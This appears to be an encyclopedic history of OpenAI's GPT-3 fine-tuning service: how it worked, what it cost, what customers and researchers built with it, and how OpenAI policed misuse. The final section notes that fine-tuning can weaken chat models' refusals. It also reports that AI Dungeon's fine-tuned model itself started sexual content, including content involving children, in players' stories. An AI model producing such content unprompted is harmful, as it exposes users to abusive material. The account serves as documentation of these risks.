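# OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuning API, 2021–2024

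## What was GPT-3 fine-tuning, how did it work and what did it cost?

GPT-3 is a family of large language models that OpenAI, an American AI company, introduced in 2020. The models continue a piece of text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI sold access to them through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back. From 2021 until it closed the service on 4 January 2024, OpenAI also let API customers fine-tune GPT-3. A customer uploaded examples of a task, OpenAI trained a version of the model further on those examples, and the customer could then send requests to that version. Both the original and fine-tuned models stayed on OpenAI's servers, and customers could not download their weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes.

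GPT-3 processed text as tokens, pieces of words that average about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The collected works of Shakespeare come to about 1.2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022). OpenAI billed by the token. The prompt (the text a customer sends) and the completion (the text the model produces) together had to fit within 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words.

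### The base models and few-shot prompting

Customers could fine-tune any of four models: ada, babbage, curie and davinci, in ascending order of capability and price. All four were base models, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or refuse requests.

OpenAI never published their sizes. In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI estimated them by comparing the four models' scores on language tests with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which stated the size of each model it tested. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, ada scored 43.4% and the paper's model with 350 million parameters (weights) scored 43.6%. Davinci scored 78.1%, against 78.9% for the 175-billion-parameter model. Babbage and curie scored closest to the models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Scores matched less closely on other tests, and Gao did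 not consider the evidence ironclad. Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau repeated the estimates in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2022) but told readers not to rely on them.

A base model could do many tasks with no further training if the customer included a few worked examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. A lecture from the University of Edinburgh illustrates it with a prompt that asks for English words in French, gives three translated pairs (a sea otter, peppermint, a plush giraffe) and ends with "cheese" and an arrow for the model to complete. The examples only make clear which task the customer has in mind. They don't change the model, so the next request has to include them again. A developer at the software company Scott Logic (2021) noted that a list beginning "A: Apple, B:" might continue with fruit or with companies on the NASDAQ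 stock exchange, and that one more entry is enough to show which is meant.

The same developer found that this stopped working with long texts, because too few examples fitted under the token limit, and when the output had to follow a particular format or writing style. Fine-tuning uses the examples to adjust the model's weights instead of including them in the prompt. It can use far more examples than a prompt can hold, and each later request is shorter because it needs only the new input. However, the customer has to assemble a clean set of examples and risks overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and does worse on anything else. Rachel Lim of OpenAI told AIwire (2021) that fine-tuning mainly improved reliability, which was the difference between a good demo on Twitter and a product that people pay for.

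By July 2021 at the latest, OpenAI had opened fine-tuning in beta to everyone with API access. Customers could fine-tune ada, babbage and curie themselves but had to fill in a form if they wanted davinci, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*. That September, the default allowance was ten training runs a month. OpenAI announced the general launch on 14 December 2021 in *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), promising that fewer than 100 examples would be enough to see a benefit. OpenAI aimed the service at programmers with no background in machine learning, as Lim explained in VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins allowing customers to fine-tune GPT-3*, so it reduced the procedure to one typed command.

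### From a file of examples to a working model

Suppose a company wants to route incoming email to the right department, and has 500 old emails of about 200 tokens each that its staff have already sorted. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide advised at least 100 examples per category, so 500 would cover five departments. The company puts them into a JSONL file, a text file in which every line is a separate record. Each record pairs a prompt with the completion the model ought to give:

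```
{"prompt": "The lid was cracked. Can I return it? ->", "completion": " 3"}
```

The arrow is a separator that marks where the email ends and the answer begins. Without it, the model might continue the customer's complaint instead of sorting it. Any string would work if it appeared nowhere else in the text, and OpenAI found that, given enough examples, the choice usually changed results by less than 0.4%. The number stands for a department. OpenAI recommended numbers when there were many categories because every number below 500 was a single token, according to Ted Sanders (2022) in *Best practices for classifying text with fine-tuned models*, and a one-token answer costs little and comes with a usable probability. There is a space before the number because GPT-3's tokens for most words include the space in front.

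The prompt contains no instruction such as "sort this email", because the model learns the task from the examples. Sanders made an exception for models that do several tasks, such as one that sometimes extracts names and sometimes phone numbers.

Longer completions also needed a stop sequence, a fixed string at the end of every training completion that taught the model where to finish. Mihail Eric's *How to Finetune GPT3* used fine-tuning to extract terms from legal contracts. For a lease, the completion was the end date, "June 30, 2015", followed by a new line and three hash signs. When customers later used the model, they included the same string in the request, and the API cut the output off there.

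OpenAI supplied a tool that converted spreadsheets and other common formats to JSONL and suggested corrections. The customer then ran the command, specifying the file and the base model (curie by default). The command uploaded the file, created a training job and printed progress messages until the job finished. Jobs waited in a queue, and most took minutes, but they could take hours if the file was large or the day was busy.

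When fine-tuning finished, the API returned a name for the new model. OpenAI's *Create fine-tune* shows that the name consisted of the base model, the customer's organisation, an optional label of up to 40 characters and the time of creation. The customer put this name in the "model" field of an ordinary request to the Completions API, OpenAI's original interface, which takes a free-form prompt and returns a continuation. For the email sorter, the request would contain the new email and the arrow, limit the output to one token, and set the temperature (the degree of randomness) to zero. Customers needed nothing more to test the model or use it privately, but until late 2022 they also needed OpenAI's approval to release an application to the public.

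Each finished job came with a results file. For every training step, it listed the loss, the share of tokens the model predicted correctly and the share of completions it got entirely right. Customers could get the same figures for examples outside the training set by uploading them as a validation file.

### What the training optimised

Fine-tuning continued the training that had produced GPT-3 in the first place, on different text. The model takes in an example token by token and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token which actually comes next gets a higher probability. The fine-tuning API added one refinement, a lower weight on the prompt than on the completion. Up to a scaling constant, the quantity it minimised for each example was:

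```
loss = − Σ log p(completion token | all earlier tokens)
       − w × Σ log p(prompt token | all earlier tokens)
```

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and w is a setting called the prompt loss weight. If w were 1, the tokens in customers' emails would count as much in training as the tokens in the answers, so the model would learn to write emails as well as sort them, while at 0 it would learn only from the answers.

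In May 2022, Sanders gave the default weight for prompt tokens as 0.1. By the end of that year it had dropped to 0.01, the figure in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022). This was a large change for a task like the email sorter, where an example has about 199 prompt tokens and one answer token. The prompt counted about twenty times as much as the answer at 0.1, and only about twice as much at 0.01. Sanders had already warned that with long texts and short labels, most of the model's learning could go towards the prompts, and advised lowering the setting. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers tried five values from 0.01 to 0.2 on 100 summarisation examples and chose the lowest.

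It was less clear whether the prompt loss weight should be zero. Sanders reported that zero was usually worse, and guessed that some training on the prompts preserved the model's general command of language. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Instruct* that zero worked better for them. The two findings are compatible because Sanders was writing about labels, which give the model very little to learn from, while Wang and colleagues were training davinci to write answers that averaged 19 words.

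By default, training ran for four epochs, or full passes through the file. The default batch size, the number of examples used for each adjustment of the weights, was about 0.2% of the number of examples in the file, up to a maximum of 256, which was reached at 128,000 examples. For 500 emails, that meant a batch size of one and 2,000 adjustments. The default learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 times the rate OpenAI had used to train the base model, with higher multipliers for larger batches.

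Customers could change these settings but seldom gained much by doing so. In Sanders's tests, ten epochs did about as well as four, and batch sizes from 0.01% to 2% of the training file worked decently, though 5% and 10% did poorly. More data helped most, and each doubling of the number of examples improved results by a roughly constant amount. For tasks that required longer writing, OpenAI suggested at least 500 examples, a lower learning rate and only one or two epochs.

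During the beta, every job had to start from one of the four base models, so a customer with new data had to retrain on the old and new examples together. OpenAI later let customers start from fine-tuned models created after 21 April 2022 and train them on the new examples alone.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

Customers could see the settings, but Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not revealed which parameters the service updated or which optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) it used. An engineer writing for Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, saw the loss fall in steps on some jobs and concluded that OpenAI was probably changing the learning rate on a schedule during training.

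The bigger unknown was whether each fine-tuned model was a full copy of GPT-3. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model take up 350 gigabytes, which is a lot to store and load for a customer who has sent in 500 emails. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) requires much less storage per customer because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains pairs of much smaller matrices whose product is added to them. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* guessed from the prices that OpenAI used a similar method. OpenAI's documentation didn't explain the method used by the service's successor either, so *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), which trained newer OpenAI models, also assumed LoRA.

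This mattered most for research. Researchers who fine-tuned davinci could report their data and settings, but nobody could reproduce the training elsewhere or tell whether a disappointing result was due to the model or the method.

### What it cost

Training was free during the beta, and customers paid only to use the fine-tuned model. On 8 December 2021, six days before the general launch, OpenAI began charging for training at half the base model's usage price per token. It billed for the number of tokens in the training file multiplied by the number of epochs, or passes through the file.

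The table below gives the final prices in US dollars per million tokens. The two right-hand columns show what the same models cost without fine-tuning, before and after OpenAI cut those prices on 1 September 2022.

| Model | Training | Use of fine-tuned model | Use of base model, before cut | Use of base model, after cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $0.40 | $1.60 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| babbage | $0.60 | $2.40 | $1.20 | $0.50 |
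| curie | $3.00 | $12.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| davinci | $30.00 | $120.00 | $60.00 | $20.00 |

Using a fine-tuned davinci model cost $0.12 per thousand tokens, according to the price list of September 2022. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired products, misprints the price as $120, which is a thousand times too high.

For the email sorter, 500 emails of 200 tokens each make a 100,000-token file, or 400,000 trained tokens over four epochs. Training costs $0.16 on ada and $12 on davinci. Research jobs could cost more and still be inexpensive. Wang and colleagues paid $338 to train davinci for two epochs on about 82,000 examples. At $30 per million trained tokens, that implies an average of about 68 tokens per example.

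Most of the money went on using the model, and the saving there was less certain than OpenAI's talk of shorter prompts suggested. Suppose the company had stayed with few-shot prompting on base davinci, putting half a dozen sorted emails before each new one, for a request of 1,500 tokens. At the prices after September 2022, that request costs $0.03. The fine-tuned model needs only the new email, the separator and the answer, say 210 tokens, which cost $0.0252 on fine-tuned davinci. The request is a seventh as long but costs only 16% less, because each token costs six times as much. If the new request were longer than 250 tokens, fine-tuning would raise the bill. Even at 210 tokens, the company would have to sort 2,500 emails to recover the $12 it had spent on training.

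Before the price cut, the few-shot request cost $0.09 and the fine-tuned one cost $0.0252, the same as after the cut. Fine-tuning therefore saved 72% per request. A fine-tuned token cost only twice as much as a base one, so fine-tuning broke even on a request if it halved the length. The savings covered the cost of training within 186 emails.

In *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*, an OpenAI employee who signed as Angela (2022) credited the price cut to more efficient models and said it did not apply to fine-tuned ones. Replying to a customer in the same thread, OpenAI said it planned to lower those prices too, but it never did so for GPT-3. The rates were unchanged in a March price list from OpenAI (2023) and when the service closed.

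VentureBeat's *OpenAI is reducing the price of the GPT-3 API* offered two possible reasons for the pricing of fine-tuned models. OpenAI might have made its money from business customers through these models, or they might cost more to run, because all customers can share one base model while each fine-tuned model needs its own running copy. The second explanation is weaker if OpenAI used LoRA, because the small matrices it trains for many customers can share one copy of the base weights.

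The most reliable way to save money was to use a smaller model. The 210-token request costs about $0.0003 on fine-tuned ada, about 1/90 of the cost of the few-shot request to base davinci, and the $0.16 spent on training is recovered by the sixth email. This works only if ada can do the task. OpenAI thought it usually could for classification, and recommended it for that use. Sanders estimated that model sizes typically differed by about a percentage point on simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, but he expected the larger models to be worth their price on harder tasks.

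## What did customers and researchers build with it, and how much did it help?

Several companies were using fine-tuned GPT-3 models before the general launch in December 2021. Peter Welinder, who ran OpenAI's commercial products, said in the Weights & Biases podcast interview *Peter & Boris* that a few selected customers had fine-tuned models within about six months of the API's opening and at first paid by the hour for the processors. OpenAI presented four customers as case studies at the launch, and the press reported a fifth. These customers' results are most of what OpenAI made public about the service's commercial performance, and they are hard to check. Researchers used the same API and published their methods, so their results are easier to judge.

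### What the launch customers built

Keeper Tax, an app that helps freelancers file their taxes, used its fine-tuned models to find deductible expenses by extracting text from users' bank transactions and classifying the transactions. Each week it added about 500 new examples to the training data. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose by about one percentage point a week, from 85% to 93%.

Viable turned large amounts of customer feedback into written reports on the main complaints, compliments, requests and questions. With fine-tuning, its accuracy in summarising feedback rose from 66% to 90%. Sana Labs, which runs a learning platform for businesses, generated questions and other course content. The untuned model wrote grammatical but generic material, and OpenAI credited fine-tuning with a "60% improvement".

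Elicit, a research assistant, searched for paper abstracts relevant to a user's question, then used a fine-tuned model to write out what each paper claimed, if anything, about the question. The results were 24% easier to understand, 17% more accurate and 33% better overall than with prompting alone.

Koko, a peer-support platform offering crowdsourced cognitive therapy, fine-tuned a model to reflect the growing number of eating disorders during the pandemic. Rachel Lim of OpenAI described this to VentureBeat as an example of keeping a model up to date, but gave no figure for how well it worked.

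A company's need for fine-tuning depended on how often its product could be wrong. Welinder estimated that few-shot prompting gave an acceptable output about 30% of the time on some tasks and 70% on simpler ones, while a product usually needed more than 90%. Software for advertising copywriters could work with a 30% rate because it offered several drafts. If each draft has a 30% chance of being usable, and the chances are independent, at least one of five will be usable 83% of the time. Keeper Tax couldn't reasonably give its users several answers about whether a dinner was deductible. Lim told AIwire that the threshold for some customers was between 85% and 95% accuracy.

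### How far to trust the figures

All these numbers came from OpenAI and its customers. They published no test sets, did not say how many cases they had tested, and mostly did not explain how they scored the results. The missing scoring details matter less for Keeper Tax, since a transaction is either in the right category or not. But a summary of customer feedback can omit a common complaint or invent one, and OpenAI didn't say which errors counted against Viable's summaries. It also didn't say what had improved by 60% at Sana Labs. Elicit's percentages are ambiguous too. If prompting alone was accurate 60% of the time, a 17% improvement could mean about 70% or 77% accuracy.

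Unlike the other figures, Keeper Tax's eight-point gain seems to measure the benefit of more training data rather than the benefit of fine-tuning over prompting. OpenAI described the weekly additions of data as raising accuracy from 85%, which suggests that an early fine-tuned model scored 85%. Weekly gains of one point are also hard to measure. A score of 93% on 500 test transactions has a margin of error of about two points either way, so Keeper Tax would have needed several thousand test transactions to be confident about any single week's gain.

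OpenAI also quoted three results from unnamed customers, but two of them are probably the same result. It said one customer increased correct outputs from 83% to 95%, and one reduced unreliable outputs from 17% to 5%. Subtracting the first pair of numbers from 100 gives the second pair.

The third customer halved its error rate by adding new data from its product each week. This could well be Keeper Tax, which also added data weekly and whose error rate fell from 15% to 7%. OpenAI did not confirm either match.

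### How much more data helped

As a formula, OpenAI's rule that each doubling of the data brings a roughly constant gain looks like this, with a and b depending on the task:

```
accuracy ≈ a + b × log2(number of examples)
```

In Welinder's example, a model's error rate falls from 10% to 8% when the customer doubles the data, and to 6% when the customer doubles it again. A customer starting with 500 examples would need 500 more for the first two-point gain, 1,000 for the second and 2,000 for the third. OpenAI called this a linear improvement, but each new example helps less than the one before, and Sanders described it as diminishing returns. The pattern also can't continue forever, since five doublings would bring the error rate to zero. Welinder recommended it mainly for budgeting. A customer could double a small dataset, see how much the model improved, and estimate the labelling cost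 of reaching a target accuracy.

Keeper Tax's steady progress doesn't fit the rule well. If it began with 500 examples, it would have had 4,500 eight weeks later, a little over three doublings, so its eight-point gain would average about 2.5 points per doubling. The rule would then predict a gain of 2.5 points in the first week and only 0.4 in the eighth. Starting with more data would even out the weekly gains, but would require an implausibly large gain from each doubling. With 10,000 examples at the start, each doubling would have to add more than 16 points, when the model's error rate was only 15%.

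One possible explanation is that Keeper Tax, according to VentureBeat, concentrated on examples where the model had performed below a certain threshold. Five hundred of those should teach the model more than 500 random transactions, most of which it already classified correctly. "About 1%" may also have been an average of larger early gains and smaller later ones.

OpenAI was less consistent about the minimum number of examples. At the launch, it supported its promise that fewer than 100 examples could help by citing research from that June, probably its study of training GPT-3 to follow chosen values. In its fine-tuning guide, OpenAI called for at least a few hundred high-quality examples to beat a good prompt on a base model.

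### Grade-school maths

OpenAI itself demonstrated fine-tuning on maths word problems, such as working out how many pieces of laundry someone must clean per hour to finish 80 between 8 a.m. and noon. It fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-3 on about 8,000 examples and reported two to four times the accuracy of prompting.

That multiple started from a low base. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which has 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each taking two to eight steps. Its fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model, close to curie's estimated size, solved 20.6% of the test problems. If this was one of the two models in OpenAI's comparison, prompting had solved only 5% to 10%.

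The form of the training examples made a large difference. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the same model to give the final answer without the steps, its score fell to 5.2%. One-token completions worked well for sorting email, but to solve these math problems the model had to write out intermediate results before it could use them.

The doubling rule didn't hold for these maths problems, where Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise by a steady amount with each doubling of the data. They estimated that the 175-billion-parameter model would need at least 100 times as many examples to solve 80% of the problems. They published this two months before OpenAI's launch post, which gave the doubling rule and the maths results in consecutive paragraphs.

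They got better results by training a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one. With enough training data, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) later reached 81.5% with a similar pair of models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, about babbage's estimated size. They trained on 12.3 million problems with Python solutions, generated by GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model. That is about 1,600 times as many problems as in the original training set, and far more than a customer could write by hand.

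### Teaching davinci to follow instructions

Wang and colleagues tested whether davinci could learn to follow instructions from examples it had written itself. They started with 175 handwritten tasks, each with an instruction and a worked answer. They repeatedly showed davinci eight instructions, six handwritten and two of its own, and had it write more. Davinci then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks. For classification tasks, they had it choose the label first and write an input to match, because otherwise its inputs mostly fit one label. For grammar checking, for example, it mostly wrote sentences without mistakes. After filtering out near-duplicates and obvious failures, they fine-tuned davinci on the remaining set of about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples.

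They then gave the model 119 unfamiliar tasks, with a description of each but no worked examples. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, up to a maximum of 100. Base davinci scored 6.8 and the fine-tuned version 39.9. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions using human demonstrations, scored 40.8. On 252 new instructions for everyday uses such as writing emails, human raters found the fine-tuned model's answers acceptable only 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001's.

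The training examples were often wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 and found that only 54% were valid in every part. Davinci had also generated all of them itself, so it is unlikely to have learned many facts from them. It could learn to treat a request as something to answer, and to stop when the answer was complete. Base davinci tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and carry on. The test also gave the base model no stop sequence and none of the worked examples that a customer would normally put in a prompt, so the rise from 6.8 overstates the advantage of fine-tuning over competent few-shot prompting.

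Comparing different training sets avoids that problem. Davinci scored 37.9 after training on a public collection of tasks prepared by people, slightly less than after training on its own examples. Training on tasks from the same collection as the test raised the score to 49.5, so similar examples helped considerably. As the training set grew, human ratings almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, and the benchmark score after a few hundred. The model also did 10% better in the human ratings when the researchers had a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the answers in its training set.

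### Imitating a philosopher

Fine-tuning could also teach a model to write like a particular person. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, trained davinci for four epochs on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best. The 425 participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, and would have been right 20% of the time by guessing.

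The researchers had expected experts on Dennett to distinguish his answers from the model's 80% of the time. The 25 experts did so 51% of the time, and on two of the ten questions they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that the model reproduced Dennett's style but did not reliably express his views. Training on next-word prediction helps explain this, since a sentence can sound like Dennett while stating something he rejected. The experiment also can't show how much fine-tuning on his books contributed, because all the machine answers came from the fine-tuned model. Base davinci had probably already been trained on a good deal of text by and about Dennett.

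Elicit may have seen a similar pattern. It reported a larger gain in how easy its summaries were to understand than in their accuracy. A company that judged fine-tuned text by how it read could easily have overestimated its accuracy.

### Predicting chemical properties from a few examples

In chemistry, researchers could compare a fine-tuned model's predictions with known values and with those of specialised methods. In *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?* (2022), Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit turned chemical data into questions of the form "What is the [property] of [material]?" and used the answers as completions. Their experiments cost about $1,000 in total.

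One dataset covered photoswitches, molecules that change shape under light. The model had to predict which of five ranges contained the wavelength at which a molecule absorbs light. The researchers described each molecule either by its systematic chemical name or in SMILES, a compact notation for its structure. Caffeine, for example, is 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione by name and `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C` in SMILES. The researchers compared the model mainly with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a molecule's properties from those of similar molecules.

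The table gives micro F1, which in a task like this normally equals the share of molecules placed in the correct range.

| Training examples | GPT-3, chemical names | GPT-3, SMILES | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 300 | no result | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The two methods look closer on the paper's "accuracy" measure, where GPT-3 with names scored 0.82 and the Gaussian process 0.75 after ten examples. That measure appears to average five yes-or-no judgements, one for each range, so random guessing would score 0.68. The 0.64 also needs some caution, because GPT-3's F1 score was only 0.34 when every range counted equally, however few molecules it contained. GPT-3 therefore did much worse on some ranges than on others.

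GPT-3's advantage with ten examples depended on the chemical names. Jablonka and colleagues suggested that names divide a molecule into meaningful building blocks, such as "methyl". Their further tests supported this, as GPT-3 did better when they grouped atoms into such blocks and worse when they replaced chemical symbols with arbitrary numbers. With 300 examples, the Gaussian process was ahead. When the task was to predict the wavelength as a number, the two were almost level after 50 examples, with average errors of about 27 nanometres, but after 350 the Gaussian process's average error was 14 nanometres and GPT-3's was 21.

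The group later extended the work in the journal article *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*. On high-entropy alloys, which combine several metals, GPT-3 trained on 50 examples matched models trained on more than 1,000, according to Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* described the alloy results as comparable accuracy from fewer examples. GPT-3's original training data might have included some of the answers from the web, so the researchers also tested it on alloys with no exact match in a Google search. Berend Smit, one of the researchers, told the University of Jena (2024) that convenience was the crucial point, and compared using the model to searching the literature.

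*Fine-tuning GPT-3 for machine learning electronic and functional properties of organic molecules* also found fine-tuning effective, at least for sorting molecules into broad classes. The fine-tuned model's predictions remained accurate even when the researchers removed atoms or chemical groups from the molecules' descriptions.

OpenAI kept the model weights private, which limited how far chemists could investigate why this worked. Jablonka and colleagues could not examine the fine-tuned models' embeddings, the internal numbers that represent each piece of text, and by 2022 they were repeating their experiments on GPT-J, a smaller model that anyone could download. *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science applications* later tested GPT-J and two newer open models. All three beat traditional machine learning at simple classification in most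 cases, but their success on harder problems depended on the question and the amount of data.

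## How did OpenAI control fine-tuned models, and what misuse was feared?

OpenAI trained its later chat models to refuse some requests, and fine-tuning such a model can weaken its refusals. The GPT-3 base models had no refusals to weaken and would continue almost any text, fine-tuned or not. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI warned API users that they were working with "the raw model", with no filter on biased or negative responses. Fine-tuning could make a base model more reliable at a particular task, including a harmful one. The same kind of training that taught Keeper Tax's model to classify transactions could teach another model to write spam from a very short prompt.

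OpenAI therefore had to control the service from outside the model, by deciding which customers got access, which applications they could release and what they could generate, and by monitoring what they did. It could do this because customers never held the weights. When OpenAI launched the API in 2020, it said one reason for not publishing GPT-3 was that it could cut off an API customer whose application proved harmful, but could not recall a model people had already downloaded.

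### From advance approval to monitoring

In 2020, every application had to pass a review before its developer could offer it to the public. OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt. The email sorter would have been easy to approve, since its only output is a department number. Developers of riskier products could filter the output, limit its length and topics, or have a person check it.

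OpenAI published guidelines on which applications it would accept, and by February 2021 they ruled out generators of tweets and Instagram posts. But according to *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of Packt's handbook for GPT-3 developers, the only way to find out whether an application would be approved was to submit it.

During the 2021 beta, a customer whose application was already approved asked whether adding a fine-tuned model meant a second review. OpenAI replied that it would like everyone to get in touch when they were ready for production, so that it could discuss safety and collect feedback, but it did not formally require this.

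On 18 November 2021, less than four weeks before the general launch of fine-tuning, OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist for GPT-3. Developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately, though they still needed approval before releasing an application. OpenAI also published new content guidelines that prohibited nine categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. Customers could not knowingly generate such content or let others generate it. OpenAI banned adult content because its system couldn't yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

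A year later OpenAI dropped advance approval in two steps, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2023). From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer if they followed the rules. From 9 November, they didn't have to register applications, and OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. On 15 February 2023 it merged its rules on uses and content into a single policy. If a customer broke the rules, OpenAI could ask for changes to the product, or suspend or close the account. A customer who lost the account also lost access to any fine-tuned models.

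For almost the last 14 months of the service, a customer could fine-tune davinci and release a product built on it without telling OpenAI.

### AI Dungeon

The most serious known case began earlier, under an arrangement with one customer, a Utah startup called Latitude. In Latitude's text adventure game, AI Dungeon, players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 on an earlier OpenAI model that anyone could download, and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. The following month, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton explained on Twitter that the company had fine-tuned GPT-3 on text adventures (nickwalton00, 2020). OpenAI did not open fine-tuning to all API customers until about a year later.

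OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Many players used the game for erotica. One player discovered a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories, analysed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31%.

In early 2021, OpenAI and Latitude found that some AI Dungeon stories contained sexual content involving children, but they gave different accounts of the discovery. OpenAI told WIRED that a new monitoring system had revealed the problem in April and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had noticed players publishing such stories and had itself started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude was describing published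 stories and OpenAI's system could also monitor private ones.

Latitude recalled having to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked ordinary material for an adventure game, such as fantasy violence. It built its own and turned it on as a test on 26 April 2021 without telling players. The filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop", and VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* described a player whose character, a mother, could not hug her children goodbye before work. Players also posted examples of stories that the filter should have caught but missed. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and its system automatically banned some players, including some who had done nothing wrong. Latitude stopped the manual review in August.

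Players then discovered unsafe text in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude admitted that it should have screened the data better. It removed the text and trained a new model, but that model still produced unsafe content. Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. It also acknowledged that it had banned some players for passages they had not written.

Others saw the model introduce sexual content too. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, recalled in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that users started some of the sexual scenes, including those involving children, and the AI started others. A reporter for Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* turned off the game's safe mode and began a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom. The story soon became graphic.

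### Who or what caused the output?

An unsafe passage in AI Dungeon could come from the player's request, Latitude's training data, the base model or a combination of them. These causes were hard to separate because, for each new passage, the game sent the model roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the story, which included both the player's words and the model's own. If the model introduced a sexual theme, that theme became part of the next prompt, and the model was likely to continue it. Anyone who read only the latest exchange could easily blame the player for something the model had started several turns earlier.

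A complete record of the story, with each passage marked as the player's or the model's, would show who raised the theme first, but not whether the model had learned it from Latitude's data or OpenAI's. To find that out, someone would have to run the same stories through the base model, the original fine-tuned model and one trained on cleaned data, and compare how often each produced unsafe text.

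Latitude's retraining was part of such a test. Because the problem continued after the cleaning, the unsafe examples can't have been the only cause. But Latitude gave no rates for the old and new models, so the examples could still have made the problem much worse. It also didn't explain how it knew what OpenAI's base model contained. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI admitted in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic text from the training data as aggressively as it might have.

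Monitoring for misuse also led to a leak. To help detect sexual content involving children, OpenAI had shared some AI Dungeon text with a data-labelling company without Latitude's knowledge. In May 2021 a contractor on the labelling work posted about 100 excerpts on the message board 4chan, according to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*. Latitude later moved to other AI providers.

Some players left sooner. Within days of the new filter, more than 6,000 people had joined the online community of NovelAI, a planned rival built on GPT-Neo. OpenAI's conditions for using GPT-3 did not apply to GPT-Neo, which anyone could download.

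### Changing a model's values with 80 examples

While OpenAI was dealing with AI Dungeon, two of its researchers, Solaiman and Dennison, were testing fine-tuning as a way to make GPT-3 safer. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), they chose eight sensitive topics, including health, terrorism and relationships, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of appearance.

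The researchers then assembled 80 questions and answers. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten targeted areas where the model had done poorly. The answers were 40 to 340 words long. A professional writer wrote them because an earlier set by one of the researchers had led to substandard output. The researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3 for two epochs. At the prices OpenAI later charged customers, fine-tuning davinci this way would have cost less than $3, so the writer must have cost far more than the training.

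For comparison, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 well-written passages, taken from books and Wikipedia articles, that promoted no particular position. They asked each model 40 new questions, five per topic, and collected three answers to each. Human raters, who did not know which model had written an answer, scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the chosen position. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the base models on all eight topics, and the largest model improved most. The table gives its average scores on four topics.

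| Topic | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The gains varied widely, and each average rests on only 15 answers. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the base model answered yes and began to give reasons, while the fine-tuned model answered that no moral grounds could justify them. The fine-tuned model's answer to a child describing sexual abuse by a teacher showed the limits of the method. It identified the abuse and suggested telling someone who could help, such as the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice.

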